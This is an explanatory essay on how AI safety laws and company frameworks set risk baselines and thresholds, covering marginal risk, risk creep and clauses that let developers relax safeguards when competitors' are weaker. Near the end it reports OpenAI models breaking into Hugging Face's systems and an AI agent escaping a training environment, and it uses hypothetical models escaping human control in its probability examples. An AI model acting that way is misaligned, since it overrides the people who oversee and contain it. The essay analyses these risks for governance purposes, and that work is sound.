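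From 2027, the law requires California's Department of Technology to consider every year whether the definitions still reflect technological developments, and to send recommendations to the legislature. The department cannot change the 10^26 threshold itself, so it stays the same unless legislators act. The European Commission, by contrast, can change its threshold without a new law.

The law's definition of catastrophic risk compares the information a model provides with what is available elsewhere. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, a foreseeable risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve certain kinds of conduct, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon. The definition excludes risks from information that a model provides if that information is already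 publicly accessible in a substantially similar form "from a source other than a foundation model".

A foundation model is essentially a general-purpose AI model. Suppose a chatbot gives a user the steps for making a toxin. The exclusion applies if the same steps are in a public textbook, but not if the only other source is a competitor's chatbot. The baseline therefore rises as people publish more, but another company's AI model does not raise it.

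This exclusion may be hard to apply. Someone could post a chatbot's answer on a public website, and a developer might then argue that the website is a source other than a foundation model. The exclusion would be harder to evade if it also covered text that an AI model originally produced, though regulators would often struggle to prove where a text came from.

New York's RAISE Act also uses a threshold of 10^26 operations. The version the state legislature passed in June 2025 also covered some models made by distillation, in which developers train one model on the outputs of another. A distilled model can be quite capable with much less compute, so covering such models addressed one weakness of a compute threshold. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on changes that brought it closer to California's law. The act takes effect in January 2027.

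### One model in 2025 and 2027

A hypothetical closed model is trained with 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP and released in September 2025 by a company with $2 billion in revenue. It is among the best in the world, and its training used 30% as much compute as the largest known run. In September 2027, another company with the same revenue releases a model with the same training compute and abilities. If the compute of the largest run grows fivefold a year, the second model used only about 1% as much as the largest run. By then, a better open-weight model, trained with more compute, is also available.

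| Rule | First model, September 2025 | Equal model, September 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Systemic-risk duties apply | Duties apply unless the developer shows that the model is not among the most advanced |
| EU Code, protection against theft | Applies | Exempt, because a better open-weight model exists |
| EU Code, lighter duties | Unlikely, since few earlier models are as capable | Possible if the developer already has a model of equal or greater ability that it has assessed as safe |
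| US export rule, had it survived | Licence required for many countries | No licence required |
| California | Developer covered once the law takes effect in January 2026 | Covered |
| New York | Developer covered once the law takes effect in January 2027 | Covered |

The second developer could have some trouble with the European Commission because its model exceeds the fixed threshold fifteenfold, although being far below the frontier counts in its favour. If the Commission had raised the threshold to 10^27 FLOP by then, the Act would not presume systemic risk and the developer would not have to notify anyone.

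The first model may still be on sale in 2027. It came out after 2 August 2025, so its EU duties applied from the start. The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* give developers until 2 August 2027 to comply for models released before that date in 2025. The better open-weight model would end the developer's commitment under the Code to protect the first model against theft, but its commitments on misuse would still apply.

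## Is a new model's risk compared with the world of 2023 or the world of today?

The legal definitions mostly determine which models a regulator examines. A developer also has to judge how much risk each new model adds, which depends on what the world would be like without that model.

*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* (Chen and Alaga, 2025) describes two baselines for judging a new model's risk. A pre-AI baseline is a world without modern AI, for example one with only the technology of 2023, and it stays fixed. A post-AI baseline includes the riskiest models already available, so it moves whenever someone releases a more dangerous model.

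Suppose novices can complete 20% of the steps in a dangerous laboratory procedure with the tools of 2023, 50% with the best AI model now available, and 55% with a new model. The new model adds 35 percentage points to the pre-AI baseline and 5 to the post-AI baseline. Both figures are correct, but a developer who looks only at the 5-point increase will probably conclude that the model needs no new safeguards.

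Chen and Alaga reviewed developers' safety policies and found that developers do not consistently specify which baseline they use. The required increase over the baseline is also vague. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), every current threshold for biological threats refers to "significant", "meaningful" or "material" help, and developers have to judge for themselves what those words mean.

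Anyone using a post-AI baseline also has to decide whose models to include. Koessler and colleagues noted that a company could count its own existing systems or only those of its competitors. They were wary of counting models that competitors will probably release soon, because each company could then justify behaving recklessly on the grounds that the others are about to.

### How small steps add up

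Chen and Alaga's main worry about post-AI baselines is that each model can look safe on its own while the combined risk becomes unacceptable. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) calls this risk creep.

In an invented example, risk is how many percentage points the yearly chance of some catastrophe has risen above its 2023 level. Developers release five models in turn, and each adds 0.8 points over the best model then available. The rule calls for stronger safeguards if a model adds more than 1 point.

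| Model | Risk added since 2023 | Risk added over the best earlier model | Trigger with post-AI baseline | Trigger with pre-AI baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | does not fire | does not fire |
| 2 | 1.6 | 0.8 | does not fire | fires |
| 3 | 2.4 | 0.8 | does not fire | fires |
| 4 | 3.2 | 0.8 | does not fire | fires |
| 5 | 4.0 | 0.8 | does not fire | fires |

With the post-AI baseline, the total after *n* models can be anything up to *n* times the limit, and the trigger still won't fire. A single model that added all 4 points at once would have set it off, so the result depends on how developers divide up their progress. If they released ten models that added 0.4 points each, they would reach the same 4 points while staying further below the limit. (Counts of marine heat waves against a trailing baseline have a similar weakness.)

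A limit stated as a proportion would be looser still, because the permitted increase grows with the existing risk. If each model may raise the existing risk by a fifth, the permitted increase is 0.2 percentage points when the risk is 1% and 1 point when it is 5%. Koessler and colleagues advise against such limits because the same percentage increase means many more deaths when the cause is common, like heart attacks, than when it is rare, like shark attacks.

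*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that using existing models as the baseline could easily lead to exponential growth in risk, as investment rises and more models come out each year. If each new model adds the same amount of risk and releases come at a steady pace, the growth is only linear. Exponential growth would need either a limit proportional to the existing risk or increasingly frequent releases. Linear growth is still a serious problem if the total has no cap. The paper especially opposes comparing an open-weight model with the same developer's previous one, which it calls a slippery slope.

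The pre-AI trigger has a different fault. It fires for every model from the second onwards, so it no longer distinguishes the third model from the fifth. The measured risk still rises from 2.4 to 4 points between those two models, so a policy could keep the 2023 baseline and add further levels at, say, 2 and 3 points, each with stricter safeguards.

### What one developer can prevent

If the fifth developer in the example holds its model back, the risk stays at 3.2 points. This prevents 0.8 points of risk, so the figure of 4 points greatly overstates what the developer could have achieved. The post-AI baseline gives the more relevant number for a company deciding about one release.

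This argument is most persuasive when the earlier models are open-weight, because nobody can withdraw them. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) accepts that an open model adds minimal risk if it only replicates what is already cheap and accessible elsewhere. Safeguards also have drawbacks, such as refusing a legitimate vaccine researcher, and these are hard to justify if a malicious user can get the same answer from a free model in a few minutes.

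The argument is much weaker if one company released all five models. If the models are closed, the company can withdraw them all and bring the risk back to its 2023 level, so it can't treat the first 3.2 points as outside its control. It would be sensible to leave a developer's own closed models out of its post-AI baseline. Its own open-weight models are a harder case, because they can't be withdrawn, but counting them would reward the developer for releasing them.

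Even a competitor's freely available model may not make a new one harmless. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, examine when the total risk of misuse would stay the same if a company offered a similar ability with equally weak safeguards. Three conditions would have to hold:

- **Malicious users know about the existing model.** Many may only know the famous chatbots, and information about which model is most dangerous may not be public.
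- **They can switch to it easily.** An open-weight model can require hardware and technical skill that a chatbot on a website does not.
- **They gain nothing from using both models.** One model may be better at planning and the other at chemistry, for instance.

Williams and colleagues consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely to hold. That seems right for novices, the focus of most biological weapons thresholds. A well-funded group can find and run the best open-weight model, so the new model may well add almost nothing for them.

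Other kinds of harm depend on how many people use a model, or on how many models there are. If two chatbots give equally bad health advice, the second one still harms its own users. And if each of two models has an independent 1% chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one escapes is 1.99%. A developer that only checks whether its model is more dangerous than the existing one would find no added risk, even though the second model nearly doubles the total risk.

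A post-AI baseline should compare the total risk in a world with the new model to the total risk in a world without it. That comparison would include the extra 0.99 points, which are missed when one model is compared with another. Comparing models is tempting because developers can run the same tests on two models far more easily than they can estimate the risk in two worlds.

The comparison can also go out of date after release. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* gives the example of DeepSeek's R1, an open-weight model with stronger reasoning than its predecessors. If users can bypass such a model's safeguards, better reasoning makes misuse more practical, and further training by outsiders can weaken those safeguards. The paper suggests specifying in advance which changes call for a new evaluation. It also finds that most current evaluations do not systematically compare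 models with existing tools, so there is often little measurement to support a claim that a model adds nothing new.

Comparing risk with today's world is not reckless in itself. Williams and colleagues mention a principle in European transport regulation under which a new system must not be more dangerous than the existing state of the art. That principle becomes stricter as railways become safer. A post-AI baseline has nearly the same form, but it follows the most dangerous model available, so it becomes more permissive as AI becomes more capable.

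### The industry's reasons for and against a fixed year

According to the Frontier Model Forum, safety frameworks apply a second threshold after the capability threshold to determine whether a model is acceptable with its safeguards in place. The choice of baseline matters for both, but the Forum considers it particularly important for the second.

A developer using a static standard sets the acceptable risk at one point in time, such as 2023, and never adjusts it. In a marginal assessment, the developer instead considers what the new model adds to what is already possible.

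The Forum says static standards offer consistency and clear benchmarks, but gives three reasons against them. They could put a developer at a disadvantage if its competitors use weaker safeguards. Developers may be unable to maintain static standards without industry-wide or international standards. Threats also change over time, sometimes for reasons unrelated to AI.

The first two reasons are about competition, and the Forum's members are the companies that would bear the cost of a static standard. The reasons can still be sound, because a standard protects nobody if every developer abandons it. But they are at least as good an argument for applying the static standard to all developers as for dropping it.

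The third reason is partly right. If laboratory equipment becomes cheaper, for example, more people could make a pathogen even if AI does not improve, and a risk assessment should account for that. A developer can update the equipment in its baseline and still keep the AI models of 2023.

Marginal assessments can respond to such changes, but the Forum acknowledges that they allow risk creep and that an irresponsible developer could shift the baseline for everyone by releasing a risky model. In the five-model example, a careless company might release a sixth model that takes the total from 4 points to 10. A careful company could then release a model at 10.8 points and report an increase of only 0.8.

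The Forum leaves the choice open. It suggests that developers could keep their safety standards at least as strict as those of the current ecosystem, and share enough information about their safeguards for others to check. This would keep any one company from falling behind the rest, but all of them could still become laxer together.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that developers still use a mixture of baselines, and warns that shifting baselines could let the absolute risk from AI rise undetected.

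### The wording of current frameworks

Developers differ in which baseline they name and in where they apply it.

| Developer and date of wording | What the model is compared with | Does the baseline move? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | For novel weapons: a world with only the best AI models of 2023 | No |
| OpenAI, May 2026 | For help to novices with known weapons: the tools available in 2021 | No |
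| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | When accepting the misuse risk that remains after safeguards: other publicly available models, among other factors | Yes |
| Meta, February 2025 | For the "critical" level: what would happen without this particular model | Yes |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | Currently available tools and information, including open-weight models | Yes |
| Amazon, February 2025 | Other publicly available research or existing tools, such as internet search | Yes, though it is unclear whether AI models count |

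In May 2026, Anthropic revised its threshold for new chemical or biological weapons that could cause a catastrophe on the scale of COVID-19 or worse. A model crosses the threshold if a well-resourced team could use it to design and deploy such a weapon, when the team would "otherwise" have had to recruit one of a few world-leading specialists. A footnote explains "otherwise" with the example of a world that has access only to the best AI models of 2023.

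Without the footnote, "otherwise" would be ambiguous. Suppose a competitor's model can already replace the specialist. If "otherwise" included today's AI models, the team would no longer need to recruit anyone, so Anthropic's model would not pass the threshold. It would pass if the baseline were the AI models of 2023. Anthropic's threshold for known weapons does not specify a year.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet the company's legal duties in California and the EU, has three tiers for chemical and biological weapons, and each treats the baseline differently. A Tier 1 model gives at most a minimal advantage over public information or search engines, or slightly helps experts. This tier has no date, so its baseline moves as search engines improve. Tier 2 keeps the 2021 baseline from OpenAI's older framework. Tier 3 has no stated baseline. It covers a model that enables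 an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or that can carry out the whole process of making a biological threat without human intervention.

This arrangement is sensible because a moving baseline does little harm in the lowest tier, as long as the tier above it has a fixed one. Choosing an earlier year for the baseline makes the rule stricter. The best models of 2023 included GPT-4, which could already answer questions about biology, while in 2021 the public had no comparable chatbot. A new model will therefore show more uplift against the tools of 2021 than against those of 2023.

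Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) makes the comparison at a later stage. The company defines its critical capability levels by the abilities a model would need to cause severe harm. Once a model reaches such a level for misuse, the company considers whether the risk that remains after safeguards is acceptable. One factor is what other publicly available models can do and how well their developers protect them. Google DeepMind reasons that if those models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, releasing its own model probably adds little risk.

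That factor is missing from the corresponding test for models that could automate AI research, where the concerns include a model that acts against its developer's intentions. The omission makes sense, because a competitor's unreliable model doesn't make Google's model safer. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), an outside assessment, gave the previous version of the framework a lower score for risk tolerance because that version allowed comparisons with competitors to justify a release. The April 2026 version still allows such comparisons.

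Meta's wording is the most permissive if read literally. As Williams and colleagues quote it, a model reaches the critical level only if a threat scenario "would not occur without this particular model". If two companies have equally dangerous models, the scenario could occur with either one, so neither model is critical. According to the Frontier Model Forum, Meta does count other frontier models among the existing tools. The quoted wording is from the first version of Meta's framework, and the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) lists a version 1.1 from July 2025.

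Courts have faced this problem before. Williams and colleagues imagine a worker exposed to asbestos at five mines, when exposure at any two is enough to cause cancer. Each mine's owner can truthfully say that the worker would have fallen ill anyway. Some legal systems still hold every owner liable, because judging each owner only by whether the worker would have fallen ill without them would leave nobody responsible.

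Microsoft's and Amazon's baselines move because of the words "currently" and "existing", which presumably refer to the day of the assessment. Each new open-weight model therefore raises Microsoft's baseline. Amazon gives internet search as its example of an existing tool, which suggests a comparison without AI, but search engines now often answer questions with AI.

### Recreating an earlier year in a test

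A fixed baseline gets harder to use as it gets older. To measure uplift against the tools of 2021, an evaluator needs a comparison group that works as people did in 2021. Participants would have to use a search engine without AI answers and avoid web pages written with AI since then. Many will also have spent years learning from chatbots, and the evaluator cannot remove that knowledge. If the comparison group does better for these reasons, the measured uplift will be too small and may wrongly fall below the threshold.

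A baseline of 2023 models has a different problem, because the comparison group needs those models and developers retire old ones. Developers could solve this fairly cheaply by keeping a few of them running for researchers. Evaluators can also reuse results from old comparison groups, but only for tasks that someone tested at the time.

A post-AI baseline is easier to set up because the evaluator can give the comparison group the best model on the market. Many studies don't strictly follow either design. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* notes that human uplift studies typically compare a model with what people can find by searching the internet, sometimes without making this explicit.

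Researchers can also estimate the risk in the earlier world without recreating that world. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) starts with a scenario in which nobody uses language models. It estimates each part of the scenario, such as how often people attempt an attack and how often they succeed, from historical frequencies, incident reports, case studies and expert judgement. It then estimates the same quantities with language models in use, and the difference is the marginal risk.

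*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies this approach to cyberattacks. One scenario is a ransomware attack on a small business, in which criminals break in through a flaw in a public-facing application, steal data and demand money. The risk model links the probabilities of the steps in a network, so a change in one step affects the result. The marginal risk is the difference in risk between a world with no significant use of AI and one in which every attacker uses it fully. Like the running total in the risk creep example, this measures the effect of AI as a whole rather than the effect of one company's model.

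Ransomware attacks are common enough for past frequencies to help in estimating a baseline. Catastrophic biological attacks are so rare that the baseline has to rest largely on expert opinion. Even for ransomware, no new data will come from a world without AI, because recent records include attackers who used AI. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* acknowledges that there is no earlier rate to estimate for an AI system escaping human control. Without AI that risk is zero, so the marginal risk over a pre-AI baseline equals the total risk.

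### Reporting the total

Chen and Alaga recommend that developers state whether they use a pre-AI or a post-AI baseline and be more open about the factors behind the risk. They also want developers to be ready to reduce the aggregate risk by the time it becomes unacceptably high. A developer could follow this advice and still use a post-AI baseline for its own releases. In the five-model example, the fifth developer would report that its model adds 0.8 points and that the total is now 4.

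Reducing the total risk is much harder than reporting it, because the fifth developer controls only its own share. A government could require all five to strengthen their safeguards, but it would need to know the total first, and under a purely post-AI system nobody is responsible for calculating it.

Under its policy, Anthropic publishes a report every three to six months that estimates, for each type of threat, the absolute risk that remains after its safeguards. The company promises to acknowledge a significant absolute risk even if its own models add little to the risk from other developers' models. If it judges the industry-wide risk to be high and goes ahead partly because its own share is small, it must explain how the comparison with competitors affected the decision. The policy gives no figure for what counts as high.

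## May a developer relax its safeguards because a competitor's are weaker?

Several safety frameworks let a developer apply weaker safeguards than a capability threshold calls for, even when its model has clearly passed that threshold, if a competitor offers a similar model with less protection. The model's measured capability stays the same, and only the developer's response changes. By the same reasoning, a city could close its cooling centres during a heat wave because a neighbouring city had never opened any.

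In October 2025, Williams and colleagues found that at least six of thirteen published frameworks compared a model's risk with that of competitors' models, openly or by implication. Only Anthropic and OpenAI explained in any detail why this should be acceptable.

### OpenAI's clause

OpenAI added its clause in April 2025, in the second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*. It applies if another developer builds or releases a model with High or Critical capability and does not protect it comparably. OpenAI reasons that such a model raises the risk of severe harm for everyone and limits what its own safeguards can achieve. It may then lower the safeguards it requires for that type of risk, on four conditions:

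- It has rigorously confirmed what the other developer has done.
- It judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support this claim.

The clause drew immediate criticism (Fortune, 2025). The last condition sets a minimum, but that minimum can be very low. If OpenAI's safeguards stop 99% of dangerous requests and a competitor's stop 50%, OpenAI could go down to 51% and still be more protective. The promise not to raise the overall risk is therefore the most important condition, and OpenAI itself judges whether it has kept that promise.

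OpenAI also considers competitors in its ordinary decisions. When its Safety Advisory Group, which makes recommendations to the company's leadership, decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers, among other things, the baseline risk from other companies' models that have passed the same threshold. The four conditions don't apply to this judgement, but OpenAI promises to publish its reasons for major releases.

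It isn't clear whether OpenAI will keep the clause. When OpenAI (2026) announced its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026, it said the older *Preparedness Framework* was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. The new framework's rules for accepting risk and choosing safeguards don't mention competitors' safeguards, but they supplement the old rules rather than replace them.

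OpenAI had begun the rewrite by August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). On 1 September it was still applying the April 2025 thresholds to Astra. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September, said the company was working on a framework for its new training practices. OpenAI does not appear to have published a rewritten *Preparedness Framework* since then, so the 2025 clause presumably still applies.

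### Google's looser wording

Google DeepMind's first framework, from 2024, did not compare its models' risk with that of competitors' models. In the February 2025 version, the company wrote that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It removed that line in September 2025, but argued that some safeguards lose much of their value to society unless the whole industry applies them.

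The September version also allowed Google DeepMind to adjust its recommended protection against theft if a model was not meaningfully different from publicly available models with weaker security. None of the relevant passages quoted by Williams and colleagues requires Google DeepMind to announce an adjustment or to keep stronger safeguards than the less careful company. OpenAI's clause is an exception that takes effect when a competitor does something specific, whereas Google DeepMind treats competitors as one factor in each decision. Its April 2026 framework still does so for misuse.

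### Anthropic's change of policy

Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, allowed it to loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency. The policy's example was a clearly bad actor developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was likely and imminent. Even then, Anthropic would loosen its restrictions only in consultation with government authorities.

In October 2024 Anthropic replaced this with a much broader exception, which remained in version 2.2 of May 2025. Anthropic could now lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent measures, or was expected to do so soon, and so posed a serious risk to the world. It reasoned that it would add little to the risk. In return, it promised to acknowledge the overall risk and to press the US government to regulate. Unlike OpenAI a few months later, it did not promise to remain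 more protective than the competitor.

Version 3.0, in February 2026, went further. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of other companies from what it believes the whole industry should do. The standard for keeping catastrophic risk low is among the industry recommendations, and Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It describes its earlier policy as a commitment to reduce its own models' absolute risk to acceptable levels whatever other developers did. This slightly overstates the earlier commitment, given the exception in version 2.2, but the default did change. Anthropic could previously depart from the standard only if a competitor behaved badly, whereas the standard now applies to it only in certain situations.

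Anthropic's main reason is a collective action problem, in which everyone would be better off if all acted, but each loses by acting alone. If one developer paused to add protections while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace of AI development. The careful developer would fall behind and could no longer do safety research on the most capable models. Anthropic says "this situation has not yet arisen" but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

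Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons when it announced the change. Capability thresholds had turned out to be more ambiguous than it expected, so other companies and governments were not persuaded to act when a model came close to one. The US government had moved slowly and was prioritising competitiveness. Some of the protections needed for later models might also be impossible for a single company to provide. For example, the research organisation RAND had described security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

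That last reason has little to do with competitors. If no company can keep the best state hackers out, a company without competitors can't either, and it would have had to pause under the old policy. Anthropic needs the collective action argument to explain why it would not pause.

The evidence so far is mixed. Anthropic introduced stricter safeguards against chemical and biological misuse in May 2025, and reports that it could do so alone at a reasonable cost. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's first one, and some companies have since added comparable filters. One company's restraint seems to have encouraged others, contrary to the collective action argument. But these safeguards were fairly cheap, and Anthropic is worried about expensive ones.

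### Three promises that depend on competitors

The new policy also contains commitments that apply only in certain competitive situations. Anthropic calls a model "highly capable" if it has passed the company's threshold for automating AI research.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close | To make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and to delay development and release until it can, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
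| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | To match or exceed those competitors' overall protection, and to delay until it does |
| There is strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at a similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily to delay |

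All of these can only make Anthropic more careful. The last one takes the most careful company as its baseline, so the baseline moves towards more protection, whereas OpenAI's clause is tied to the least careful company.

The first two situations leave a large gap between them. If three competitors have highly capable models but only two can show that the risk is contained, neither promise applies. Anthropic has no lead, which the first promise requires, and the third competitor's carelessness is enough to cancel the second. Anthropic writes that it would strongly consider pausing in other situations too, but it doesn't commit to it. The gap is deliberate, since a race with one careless competitor is the case that the collective action argument is about. This case is also likely to be the most common, because a promise that needs strong evidence about every competitor will rarely take effect.

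Anthropic has made it harder to justify going ahead by pointing to a competitor's conduct. Normally its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of implementing the policy, approve each risk report and then inform the board. If marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both explicitly approve the report.

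If Anthropic also judges the risk across the industry to be high, the report must set out any benefits of continuing and what the company has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. Anthropic itself decides whether marginal risk played a "major" role, although outsiders can check the published reasoning to some extent.

### What a company would have to know

The case for matching a competitor's weaker safeguards is that a safeguard prevents little if malicious users can get the same help elsewhere. Williams and colleagues accept that this argument is intuitively reasonable, then list what a company would have to establish before relying on it.

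1. **The competitor's model has passed the capability threshold.** Companies struggle to establish this even for their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with its stricter safeguards, it had not yet determined whether the model needed them. For a competitor's model, it may have only published test results to go on, which can come from different tests or exaggerate what the model can do.
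2. **The competitor's safeguards really are weaker.** Companies keep some safeguards secret, and others don't show in a model's answers. Two companies can also reach the same level of protection by different methods. Since companies seem to lack rigorous ways of measuring their own safeguards, they are unlikely to measure anyone else's well.
3. **Relaxing its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the total risk.** The company has to decide how large an increase is meaningful, which safeguards it could reduce, and by how much.

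If a company is 80% sure of each of these three judgements and its errors are independent, it can be only 51% sure that all three are right. Its judgements may also be biased, because a company under commercial pressure has a motive to overrate its own safeguards and underrate its competitors'.

OpenAI treated its own model Astra as Critical when it could not rule out that the model had passed that threshold. Applying the same caution to a competitor's model would mean relaxing no safeguards until the facts about that model are beyond reasonable doubt. OpenAI's requirement of rigorous confirmation comes close to this standard, but Anthropic's old exception for a competitor that was "on track" to pass a threshold did not.

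### How much risk a relaxed safeguard adds

Even a company that fully understands its competitor's model may add a lot of risk by matching that model's weaker safeguards. The total risk of misuse stays the same only if malicious users know about the other model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from having both.

The risk added by relaxing safeguards depends partly on how many malicious users would otherwise have switched to a competitor. In an invented example, a hundred malicious users try to get help from a well-known chatbot, and its safeguards stop 99 of them. The developer relaxes the safeguards to save money, and they now stop only 60, so 39 more users succeed. If 40% of those 39 would have tried a competitor's less protected model, and half of those would have got what they wanted, about eight would have succeeded anyway. The other 31 are new successes. The relaxation adds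 no risk only if all 39 would have succeeded elsewhere.

The argument is even weaker for accidents, because each chatbot harms its own users. If a second company relaxes the safeguards that keep its chatbot from encouraging suicide, for example, more people are exposed and the harm grows roughly in proportion. Williams and colleagues expect the same of some structural risks, which arise from how AI changes institutions and incentives.

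For loss of control, two independent 1% chances of disaster combine to 1.99%, and ten combine to 9.6%.

Suppose that a careful developer's model has a 1% chance of escaping human control and a careless competitor's has a 5% chance. If the two risks are independent, the chance that at least one model escapes is 5.95%. If the careful developer relaxes its safeguards and its own chance rises to 2%, the combined chance rises to 6.9%, an increase of 0.95 percentage points. Without the competitor, the same relaxation would have added 1 point, so the competitor's recklessness excuses almost none of the added risk.

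The example assumes that the two models fail independently. But developers build their models with similar methods, so both might fail for the same reason, in which case the second model would add less risk. On the other hand, Williams and colleagues point out that several escaped models might exchange code and strategies, which would make them harder to control than any one alone.

### Two ways for standards to slip

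Williams and colleagues think that competitor clauses could erode safety standards even if every company judged its own case correctly. The erosion could be sudden, because if one company drops its safeguards, every other company with such a clause has grounds to relax its own at the same moment. The least responsible company then sets the standard for the industry. Each relaxation also strengthens the case for the next, because a company's refusal to help a malicious user prevents a fair amount of harm when only one other chatbot will help, but much less when four will.

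OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than its competitor would keep its safeguards from falling to the competitor's level. A company whose policy lacks that promise could lower its safeguards to that level, and OpenAI could then compare itself with either that company or the original competitor.

Safeguards can also erode slowly, through the kind of risk creep that post-AI baselines allow. The total risk can rise without more capable models, because weakening the safeguards on an existing model also increases it. If ten companies each raise the total risk by 1% of its current level every month, it grows by about 10% a month and more than triples in a year. Each company's increase looks small, and nobody may notice the trend unless a regulator or some other body tracks the total.

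A company that relaxes its safeguards may also increase its legal liability. Introducing a safeguard shows that the company knew about the risk. If it then removes the safeguard because a competitor has none, and someone is harmed, it can hardly argue that the harm was unforeseeable.

### Does marginal risk excuse too much?

David Krueger rejects the whole approach. Krueger founded Evitable, an advocacy group that wants to end the race to build AI that replaces people. OpenAI disclosed an incident during a cybersecurity test in which, as many news outlets put it, its models had "gone rogue." Krueger saw no reason to praise the company's openness. "I will celebrate when they stop putting my life at risk," Krueger said, according to Common Dreams.

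In Krueger's view, marginal risk makes unacceptable risk-taking look reasonable. Krueger compares an AI developer to a laboratory that handles dangerous viruses so carelessly that it has a 1% chance of starting a pandemic every month. If the laboratory's managers learned that another laboratory was just as careless, nobody would accept this as a reason to carry on.

Practice in other industries mostly supports Krueger's view. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to let it lower its safety standards because a competitor has caused more deaths. They mention an exception in virus research, where one more laboratory working with a virus that many others already have may add relatively little risk. That reasoning is safe there because strict regulation of the laboratories limits the total risk, but AI developers who use it have no such regulation.

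Krueger also argues that one developer's share of the risk can't be very small, because there are only three to ten frontier developers. If the total risk of human extinction is unacceptable, a tenth of it probably is too.

One reply to Krueger shows that the marginal risk can be much smaller than that. Suppose three developers each have an 80% chance of building a superintelligent AI. The fate of the world depends on the first such system, which its developer has a 90% chance of failing to make safe. The chance that at least one developer builds it is 1 − 0.2³, or 99.2%, so the chance of disaster is 89.3%. With only two developers, it would be 86.4%. The third developer therefore adds 2.9 percentage points, far less than a third of the total.

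Krueger accepted that the original estimate was too simple, but the example strengthens the case against relying on marginal risk. Each of the three developers can truthfully claim to add only 2.9 points of risk. Their contributions add up to less than 9 points, while the total is 89, so about 80 points don't appear in anyone's calculation. A rule based only on marginal risk might well let all three go ahead.

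Krueger objects, more fundamentally, that the calculation treats the other developers' behaviour as fixed. Developers could agree not to build systems that pose an unacceptable risk, and a policy that excuses each of them individually makes such an agreement less likely. The same applies to competitor clauses, because a company that announces in advance that it may relax its safeguards if others do gives those others less reason to maintain theirs.

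Defenders of the leading developers reply that people there justify their work by the belief that a careful company at the frontier improves the odds of a good outcome, not by the work's small marginal risk. These people also believe that if such a company stopped alone, less careful ones would take the lead. Krueger answers that the criticism is of companies' use of marginal risk in their rules, not of anyone's personal reasons for working there.

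The worry about handing over the lead is a reasonable argument against long pauses, but a weaker one against most other safeguards. A company can keep a filter that blocks questions about making pathogens without giving up its lead. Monitoring is more expensive. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the company's new system adds roughly 20% to the cost of the computing it monitors. That is a real disadvantage against a competitor who skips monitoring, but hardly enough to decide a race. For most safeguards, a company should have to show that it would lose its lead by keeping them before it uses this argument to drop them.

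### Have companies used these clauses?

Williams and colleagues describe no case of a company relaxing its safeguards under such a clause by October 2025. In July 2026, Anthropic wrote that the situation it was preparing for had still not arisen.

OpenAI, by contrast, did not wait for its competitors to stop before it paused training that summer. After its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Astra approached the Critical threshold, OpenAI paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks. In August its largest planned training run of that kind was still on hold. It paused the training and testing of its most capable models again in September, after an AI agent escaped from a training environment. These pauses don't show what a company would do if one threatened to last a year.

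A company could relax its safeguards without the public finding out. OpenAI would have to announce that it was using its clause, but not that its Safety Advisory Group had given some weight to competitors' models. Anthropic would have to explain its decision in a risk report, but it may redact parts of that report. Google DeepMind's September 2025 wording required no announcement.

OpenAI now wants every developer to follow shared limits on the most capable AI, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed in *People must remain in control of the future* on 30 November 2026. They argue that careful companies will otherwise fall behind, and say that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost". If every developer followed these limits, competitor clauses would lose most of their justification, because no company could gain an advantage by being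 less careful. But Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) points out that the proposal doesn't specify who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

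## Can a trigger be tied to the speed of AI progress or to human ability?

Some AI safety rules take effect when AI improves much faster than it normally does, much as a heat wave definition compares a week's temperatures with the season's. Others compare AI with people. Neither kind uses competitors' models as its baseline, so a careless company can't weaken the rule just by releasing a dangerous model. But someone still has to work out how fast AI normally improves, or how capable people are.

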